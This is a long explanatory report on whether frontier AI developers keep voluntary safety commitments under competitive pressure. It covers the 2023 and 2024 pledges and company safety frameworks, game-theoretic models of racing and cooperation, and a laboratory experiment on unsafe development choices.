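# Will AI developers keep their safety commitments when rivals compete? Models, non-ideal theory and the limits of verification

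## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as keeping a promise

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer that no law obliged it to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in extreme cases, withhold a model. They are concerned with severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. These companies also compete for customers and investors, and a company that stops to add safeguards may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. Whether companies keep their promises under that pressure is partly a matter of record and partly a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what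 others choose. Both approaches require first knowing what the companies promised and what would count as keeping those promises.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies agreed to eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find flaws) with help from outside experts; share information about risks; protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; reward outsiders who report weaknesses; make AI-generated sound and images recognisable; and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to research societal risks and develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more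 powerful overall than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Some commitments called for third-party oversight, but the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

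Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, among them Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy on severe risks that sets out what the developer will do as its models become more capable. It had to name thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA).

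The signatories promised much less about checking. They agreed to assign internal roles and resources for adhering to their commitments, and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether they do. A company that openly said it involved no outsiders would have kept that promise. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

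By December 2025 four more companies had signed and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for amending them.

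The law has since begun to require safety frameworks, so they are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for its regulatory obligations. But developers still choose much of what goes into their frameworks, including where to set the thresholds. In that sense the content remains voluntary, even where a statute requires them to follow it.

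### Four forms of commitment

Some promises are unconditional. The companies that signed in 2023 agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, whatever the model could do and whatever other companies did. An outsider can easily check whether each report exists. But an unconditional promise can also be empty. Under the seventh White House item, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to name any act that would break that commitment.

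An if-then commitment takes effect only when a model reaches some capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, described it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to build them. His worked example is a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only where determined users reliably fail to extract the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer unable to meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The attraction of such commitments is partly political, because people who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the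 same promise. The sceptics think it will require little of them beyond running the tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern with two thresholds. Once a model reaches "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At "Critical" capability, it must also have such safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what would meet that standard. In September 2023, Anthropic similarly promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

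The weakest part of an if-then promise is often the condition that triggers it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, applies what the company calls holistic judgment and recommends whether to treat a capability threshold as crossed. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. So the company that made the promise also decides whether its condition has been met. Part of Karnofsky's answer is to build in a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

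Promises of both kinds so far are unilateral, in that they bind a developer whatever its rivals do. A competitor-contingent commitment depends on what rivals do. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its required safeguards in a given area if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its own safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, with information to back that up. The clause permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards but does not require it to. Anthropic has its own version, and the current edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

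Some public goals have no binding consequence. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would build an internal method for breaking through its own chemical and biological safeguards, at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence". In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic declared the goal complete as of 6 October 2026. The goal was more precise than many firm promises, yet missing the date would have been a failure without being a breach. Anthropic classes its roadmap goals as "no hard commitments", though it concedes that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

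### Adherence, breach and their neighbours

A company adheres to a commitment when it does what the commitment requires in the situation to which it applies. To show adherence, one must establish that the promise was in force at the time, that the situation it describes arose, and that the company did what it promised. In a breach, the first two conditions hold but the company didn't do what it promised. The Seoul deadline is easy to check because publication is easy to observe. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so at least eight had missed the deadline. A rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder to apply, since people can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether the company kept its word.

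Revision means changing or withdrawing a commitment, so that later conduct no longer breaches it. Most of these documents allow revision, which can tighten a promise as well as loosen it. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. In April 2026, for instance, it recorded that it had met two roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their "approaches" evolve, provided that they publish updates with reasons. That right covers paragraphs I to VIII, including the promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model that nobody can make safe.

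A commitment can also go untested. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model with Critical capability, so its rule about halting development did not yet apply, and OpenAI had neither kept nor broken it. A scorecard that counts untested commitments as kept will therefore overstate how well all companies keep their promises, especially those with the highest thresholds. OpenAI's situation changed on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

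Finally, a company may do what it promised for unrelated reasons. White House officials conceded in 2023 that some of the companies were already doing some of what they had just pledged, and most already ran internal red-teaming, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. A company that continues its existing practices can keep its promise, but this is no evidence that promises restrain companies. Companies also sometimes show restraint when they have made no evident promise to do so. In late 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and denied that any incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Earlier promises may have shaped that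 decision, but it is hard for outsiders to tell.

### A promise withdrawn a month early

Suppose a company promises in January that it will not release any model able to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish until a certain monitoring system works. By May its engineers expect the model they are training to gain that ability in June, but the monitoring system is not ready. The company withdraws the promise in May and publishes its reasons. In June the model gains the ability and the company releases it.

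Under the definitions above, the June release counts as conduct after a revision. It is neither a breach nor adherence, because no promise was in force.

It seems better to define "breach" narrowly, so that it excludes late withdrawals, and to record the timing of each revision alongside it. If late withdrawals counted as breaches, someone would have to decide how late is too late and judge the company's motives, and a developer that corrects a badly drawn threshold in good faith would be grouped with one that is avoiding a burden. Many people will find the narrow definition too lenient, and they have a point, because a promise is supposed to bind when it becomes inconvenient. The same disagreement arose over Anthropic's 2026 policy change. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment.

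Even under the narrow definition, a company that withdraws a promise can still have broken one. OpenAI, for example, promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a system appears likely to cross a threshold. A company that had such a duty in April and did nothing that month broke its promise, even if it withdrew the promise in May. A Seoul signatory that withdrew without giving public reasons would break its undertaking on transparency.

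What the narrow definition cannot do is measure how much protection a promise gave. For that one needs more than a count of breaches. Let *s* be the probability that the promise is still in force when its condition arrives, *a* the probability that the company keeps it in that case, and *b* the probability that the company would install the safeguard with no promise in force. The probability that the safeguard is there when needed is then

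*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

If a promise still stands when it comes due, which happens with probability *s*, the company has the safeguard in place with probability *a*. If the promise has been withdrawn or was never made, that probability is *b*, so making the promise adds *s*(*a* − *b*). With the illustrative values *s* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, a count of breaches would show that the company keeps nine out of ten of the promises that come due. But the safeguard is in place only 65 percent of the time, and the promise accounts for 25 percentage points of that. Both figures are probably too high, since companies are most likely to withdraw a promise when they do not intend to have the safeguard in place anyway, which makes *b* lower in those cases than on average.

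OpenAI has come close to the hard case. In April 2025 it said it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, as the technology site The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also paused its largest training run and made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable runs, so its response did not simply loosen the rules. Still, close readers of the 2025 document had no reason to count on its wording staying the same until a model reached Critical capability.

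### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game has players, here mostly the developers, who each have a set of options, such as keeping or breaking a promise. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, including revenue, reputation and, as far as the company cares about it, public safety. A best response is the option that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium need not be good. For example, two companies can both release too early because each correctly judges that it would be worse off if it alone waited.

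In a model, a promise affects what developers do only if it changes payoffs, beliefs or options. If a statement on a website changes none of these, an analyst can leave it out and predict the same conduct.

Let *c* be the net cost to a company of installing a safeguard, after subtracting the safeguard's value to the company, and let *r* be the extra cost of failing to install it after promising to. Without a promise, the company installs the safeguard only if *c* is below zero. With one, it does so if *c* is below *r*. The promise therefore changes the decision only when *c* lies between zero and *r*, and if *c* is higher than *r*, the company breaks its promise. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 uses roughly 20 percent more computing power, The Next Web reported, and that is part of *c*. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original plan for such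 policies did not need ironclad commitments, only that "it would be embarrassing to fall short". By that reasoning, even a public goal adds something to *r*, though perhaps not enough to outweigh a large *c*. The sign of *c* is not always obvious. Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent after it announced its delay, according to Financial Times figures cited by HuffPost Greece, though share prices move for many reasons.

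A developer's best response depends on what it expects its rivals to do. It may wait for safeguards if it thinks its rival will wait too, but rush if it thinks the rival is about to release. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A promise of this kind can change a rival's expectations only if the rival has some reason to think that a company planning to break the promise would not have made it.

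A promise may also remove an option. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. While that rule stands, management cannot choose a reviewer without the Trust's approval. But the rule is part of Anthropic's own policy, so the company could restore the option by amending that policy. Amending the policy would not be enough if a statute or contract had removed the option.

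## When a rival makes it profitable to break a commitment

Suppose two developers have each promised to hold back a new model until a certain safeguard works, and both finish their models before the safeguard is ready. Each can keep its promise and wait, or break it and release. A company that releases alone takes customers from the other. If both release, neither gains much on the other and both run more risk. Whether a company does better by waiting depends on how it ranks these outcomes, and changing the value of one outcome can reverse the answer.

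### Three games

The payoffs below are those of one company. The rival's are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | Rival keeps | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 3 | 0 |
| Company breaks | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps its promise, the company gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its promise, the company gets 1 by breaking its own and nothing by keeping it. Breaking is therefore the best response to either choice. The rival can reason the same way, so both break and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Trust doesn't help, because a company has the most to gain from releasing when it is certain that its rival will wait.

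Now suppose that the lone breaker gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a product without the safeguard, and the other payoffs stay the same. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Keeping is now the best response to a rival that keeps (3 against 2), but breaking is still the best response to a rival that breaks (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both keep and one in which both break. If a company thinks its rival will keep with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from keeping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from breaking, so keeping is at least as good if *p* is at least one half. Two companies that both want to wait may still release because each doubts that the other will wait.

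The two companies may have different payoffs. Suppose one has the assurance payoffs, so it would keep its promise if it could count on its rival to do the same, while the rival has the dilemma payoffs and gains by breaking its promise whatever the first company does. The first company can predict that the rival will break, and since it would then get 0 by keeping and 1 by breaking, it breaks too. Proving its good intentions would not help, because the rival would break even if it were sure the first company would keep, so the rival's payoffs would have to change.

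A company may also break its commitment because it is unsure which kind of rival it faces. If a company with assurance payoffs thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival has the dilemma payoffs, it can think the rival at most 40 percent likely to keep its commitment, so it should break its own. Two companies with assurance payoffs that believed this about each other would both break, even though neither has the dilemma payoffs.

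The rival loses the same customers whether the company breaks its promise or withdraws it the day before releasing. The games therefore apply to late revisions as well as to breaches, though a revision may embarrass the company less.

Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous they think it would be to win. An August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models two sides, either companies or countries, that can each pause or build a superintelligent AI. Winning with a system that stays under control is worth *W*, and the loser loses the same amount. With probability *q* the winner loses control of its system, and each side loses *D*. If both pause, both get zero. If only one side builds, its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), so pausing is the best response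 to a pause and the sides are in an assurance game. Below that threshold they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

A mixed game can also arise naturally from this. Two sides could agree about *W* and *D*, but one could put the chance of losing control at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The more worried side would pause if assured that the other would too, but the less worried side would build anyway, so both build.

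In the post's model, the harm from losing the race to a rival, however great, does not affect the point at which an assurance game becomes a dilemma. But the greater that harm, the more confident a side must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. With *q* at 20 percent and *D* at nine times *W*, the model implies that a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the figure would be 62 percent.

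Karnofsky also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the post is about whether to build superintelligence at all, and it assumes that a joint pause has no downside. Most existing commitments are about much smaller decisions, such as delaying one model for one safeguard. Releasing a single model early probably adds only a small chance of catastrophe, while delaying it is certain to lose revenue. A company could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over an ordinary commitment and in an assurance game over the last and most dangerous step.

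### When the choice comes round again

Developers release models every few months, so the same two companies will face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma each round and see every breach. Each company keeps its commitment until either one breaks, then breaks in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the weight a company gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today.

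A company that always keeps gets 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). A company that breaks gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that keeping is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, or

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from breaking, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 that the company loses in each later round. The threat behind the rule is credible because after a breach each side expects the other to break, which makes breaking its own best response.

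Both companies breaking in every round is still an equilibrium, but repetition turns the dilemma into an assurance game. With *δ* at 0.8, two companies that both follow the rule get 15 each over the whole series. If one always breaks and the other follows the rule, the first gets 9 and the second gets 4. Two that always break get 5 each. A company should then follow the rule if it thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival is following it, whereas in a single round it should break however confident it is that its rival will comply.

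The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round, which is lower in a race with a final prize. If a company values next round's money at 95 percent of today's and there is a 40 percent chance that the current round decides the race, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and it still has reason to keep its promise. If the chance is 50 percent, the factor is 0.475 and it no longer does. If both companies know which round is the last, they will break their promises in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to keep them in the round before, and so on back to the start.

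A prize also makes breaking a commitment more tempting. Suppose a company that breaks its commitment while its rival keeps its own becomes ten percentage points more likely to win a prize worth 40. This raises the lone breaker's payoff from 5 to 9, so the discount factor has to be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75 for companies to keep their commitments. The actual discount factor falls as the end approaches, which makes this higher threshold harder to meet.

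Whether AI development has such an end is uncertain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the case for a definitive endpoint as speculative, and suggests that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. But it adds that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round. A company that believes the next model will settle the race may break its promise even if that belief is wrong.

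In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a more realistic version in which two firms choose their speed at every moment. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research, and "racing" means going at full speed.

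They found three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety research can't sustain pacing. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When it is high, firms can sustain pacing, and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing exactly when firms earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together. Pacing is easier to sustain when firms are more patient, as in the simple repeated game, and when safety research moves faster.

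In the low-risk range, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no shared interest in restraint that a promise could protect. Because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, a race that benefits both firms could still be terrible for everyone else.

### Five things that make keeping likelier

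Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI, name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Companies can cooperate in this sense by agreeing not to compete by cutting safety, while still competing fiercely on everything else. One of the five factors is a belief about the rival, and each of the other four corresponds to one of the payoffs in the table.

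Let *a* be a company's payoff when both companies keep their commitments, *b* its payoff when only it does, *c* its payoff when only its rival does, and *d* its payoff when neither does. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its commitment, the company should keep its own if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. In the assurance game above, the company needs to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival will keep its commitment. The table shows how a change in each payoff would lower that threshold.

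| Factor | What it changes | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the belief that the rival will keep | *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | still 50%, but now met |
| Shared upside | *a*, both keep | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | *b*, lone keeper | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | *c*, lone breaker | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | *d*, both break | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

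The payoffs that apply when the rival breaks its commitment need to change only half as much as the others to have the same effect. Protecting a company that keeps its commitment when its rival doesn't may therefore be an efficient way to help. For instance, large customers could agree to stay with a supplier that delays a model for safety reasons.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the factors are not interchangeable. More trust doesn't help, because a company that expects its rival to keep its promise still gets 5 by breaking its own and only 3 by keeping it. Someone must either lower the lone breaker's payoff below 3 or raise the payoff when both keep their promises above 5. Raising only the lone keeper's payoff, say from 0 to 1.5, produces a different game, in which a company does best to keep its promise if its rival breaks, but to break it if its rival keeps. Askell and colleagues acknowledge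 that in games of this kind, more trust makes cooperation less likely.

Many familiar institutions change these payoffs. When customers pay less for unsafe products, they lower the payoffs for breaking a commitment, alone or together, and when they pay more for safe ones, they raise the payoffs for keeping it. Liability and fines make breaking alone less attractive. According to Askell and colleagues, such incentives are the most plausible reason drug companies don't all race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. AI developers currently bear less of the cost of their failures than drug companies do, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and partly because many of the people a failure would harm are not customers.

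Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that shows more trust in its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and visible distrust can spread the same way. Disagreement about the risk is especially damaging. A company that sees little danger expects to lose little by breaking its commitment, so more cautious companies expect it to do so, and they also fear the result more.

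The paper is about "more pessimistic scenarios", in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that later entrants often do better, since they can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research. They also concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that rivals may disagree about whether someone has kept an agreement. Such disagreement is a serious problem for AI commitments, many of which are loosely worded, because a grim trigger works only if both companies recognise the same act as a breach.

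### Ahead, behind and neck and neck

So far the two companies have been level, but in a race one is usually ahead, and the size of its lead affects what each stands to gain by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues expect close rivals to find cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to change who leads. OpenAI's 2018 pledge, which they cite, would take effect just when the temptation to race was strongest. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

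*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the classic analysis of close races. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more to the score than lowering safety does. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". A disaster gives everyone 0, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

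Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level.

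If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. By staying behind it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e* before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake. This means the leader can be perfectly safe if its lead is long enough, but takes almost no precautions if the runner-up is close behind. In an intermediate case, where teams know only their own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks.

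The next table applies their formulas to one case, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. It gives the probability of a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Throughout this table, the danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about capabilities. In this model it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, but the other comparisons have exceptions outside the table. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be one of the weak ones that took risks. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. When skill matters little and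 enmity is low, making everyone's capability public is safer than having each team know only its own.

In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. Because cutting corners doesn't change who wins, the model closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but one in which teams can keep or break a commitment to many different degrees. Promises can't work in this model, since each team chooses only once and can't respond to what the others do.

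The danger here comes from knowledge about capabilities, so the result doesn't show that secrecy in general helps companies keep their commitments. In the repeated dilemma, companies need to see each other's conduct. Even for capabilities, the result depends on companies choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react to each other, and find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

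More recent work supports the worry that more competitors means more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if someone succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Askell and colleagues describe how this could be rational. A company may think its own system would be worse than no system, but still build it because it thinks a rival's would be even worse.

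A leader can also stop and let its rival catch up, an option that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader waits for it unless the lead is too valuable or safety research is too far behind. If the follower then paces too, the leader can gain by waiting. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. In one worked example at intermediate risk, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race.

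### A race in the laboratory

All these results assume that players calculate their best responses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The average age was about 28, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices and luck.

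Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, worth 2 pence. If both chose unsafe, each earned 2 units. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Each could then see the other's choice, earnings, position and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

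The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied won 50 each. But only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict who would choose unsafe.

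The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Over 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, after adjusting for position and the player's own last move. Players who opened with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. The effect of the rival's move looks weaker in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, when the player's own last move had been safe, the odds were about a third higher after an unsafe move by the rival, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

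The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each extra step of lead was associated with odds of unsafe play that were about a quarter lower. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe, the estimates instead suggest slightly more unsafe play by those ahead. Position in the race also results from earlier unsafe choices. The researchers say that these analyses were exploratory and that the coefficients do not isolate cause and effect.

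To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one opening safe and the other unsafe. Players in the model tend to switch to strategies that earn more. When this tendency is strong, "always unsafe" dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the copier that opens unsafe at 60 percent, and the copier that opens safe at 90 percent. In the version that best matched the participants, the tendency was much weaker and players switched at random more often, so all four strategies stayed in use. The researchers matched the model to the median share of unsafe choices in each group and did not work out which strategy each person used, so other sets of strategies might fit equally well.

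"Always safe" is not an equilibrium in any of the groups, because a single small breach can be very profitable in a winner-takes-all race. Against a player who is always safe, one unsafe move in the first round gives a half-step lead, which lasts to the end and wins the whole prize at little risk.

In a single round of this game, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so the round is what game theorists call a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback changes this comparison. The table shows the expected earnings of players who never change their choice, calculated with the researchers' formulas.

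| Maximum risk | Both safe | Lone unsafe player | Both unsafe | Lone safe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The race in the first row is still a deadlock. The other two are assurance games, in which playing safe is the best response to a rival who always does. With these fixed choices, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group played in that range. So the experiment can't show how people behave when both players do better if both are safe, but each gains by abandoning safety.

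The experiment shows that people may not follow their payoffs very closely. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player choosing between the two fixed strategies should play safe if there is even a 3 percent chance that the rival will. But players in that group chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Perhaps they misjudged the risk, cared about winning for its own sake, or thought little about a prize of £2.

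Companies have far more at stake than the participants did and employ people to calculate payoffs, so they may respond to them more consistently. They also have boards, investors and lawyers, who could push in either direction. The differences between the experiment's rules and reality matter more. Unsafe players endangered only their own earnings, and losing the race removed that danger, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm the losers along with everyone else. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Results may also depend on who is playing, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race with advanced language models and reports that they chose more extreme policies than people did.

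The finding most likely to hold outside the experiment is that players respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, since earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also found that people often copy their opponent's last choice. If executives behave similarly, one visible breach could lead to others even where the payoffs favour restraint. But none of the participants had promised to play safely, so the experiment cannot show whether a public promise would have made the first unsafe move less likely.

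## Commitments backed by penalties

Penalties can make it in a company's interest to keep a promise. The open questions are how large they must be, who should impose them, and whether they should fall on everyone who takes risks or only on companies that promised not to. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several colleagues have studied these questions since 2019, using models in which developers copy whoever is doing well.

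### A race between imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing for supremacy in some field of AI. A developer that always works safely finishes the race in *W* rounds. In each round, each developer works either safely, at speed 1 and a cost *c*, or unsafely, at a higher speed *s* and no cost. The two share a market income *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of this is *p* if it worked unsafely in every round, and proportionally less if only in some.

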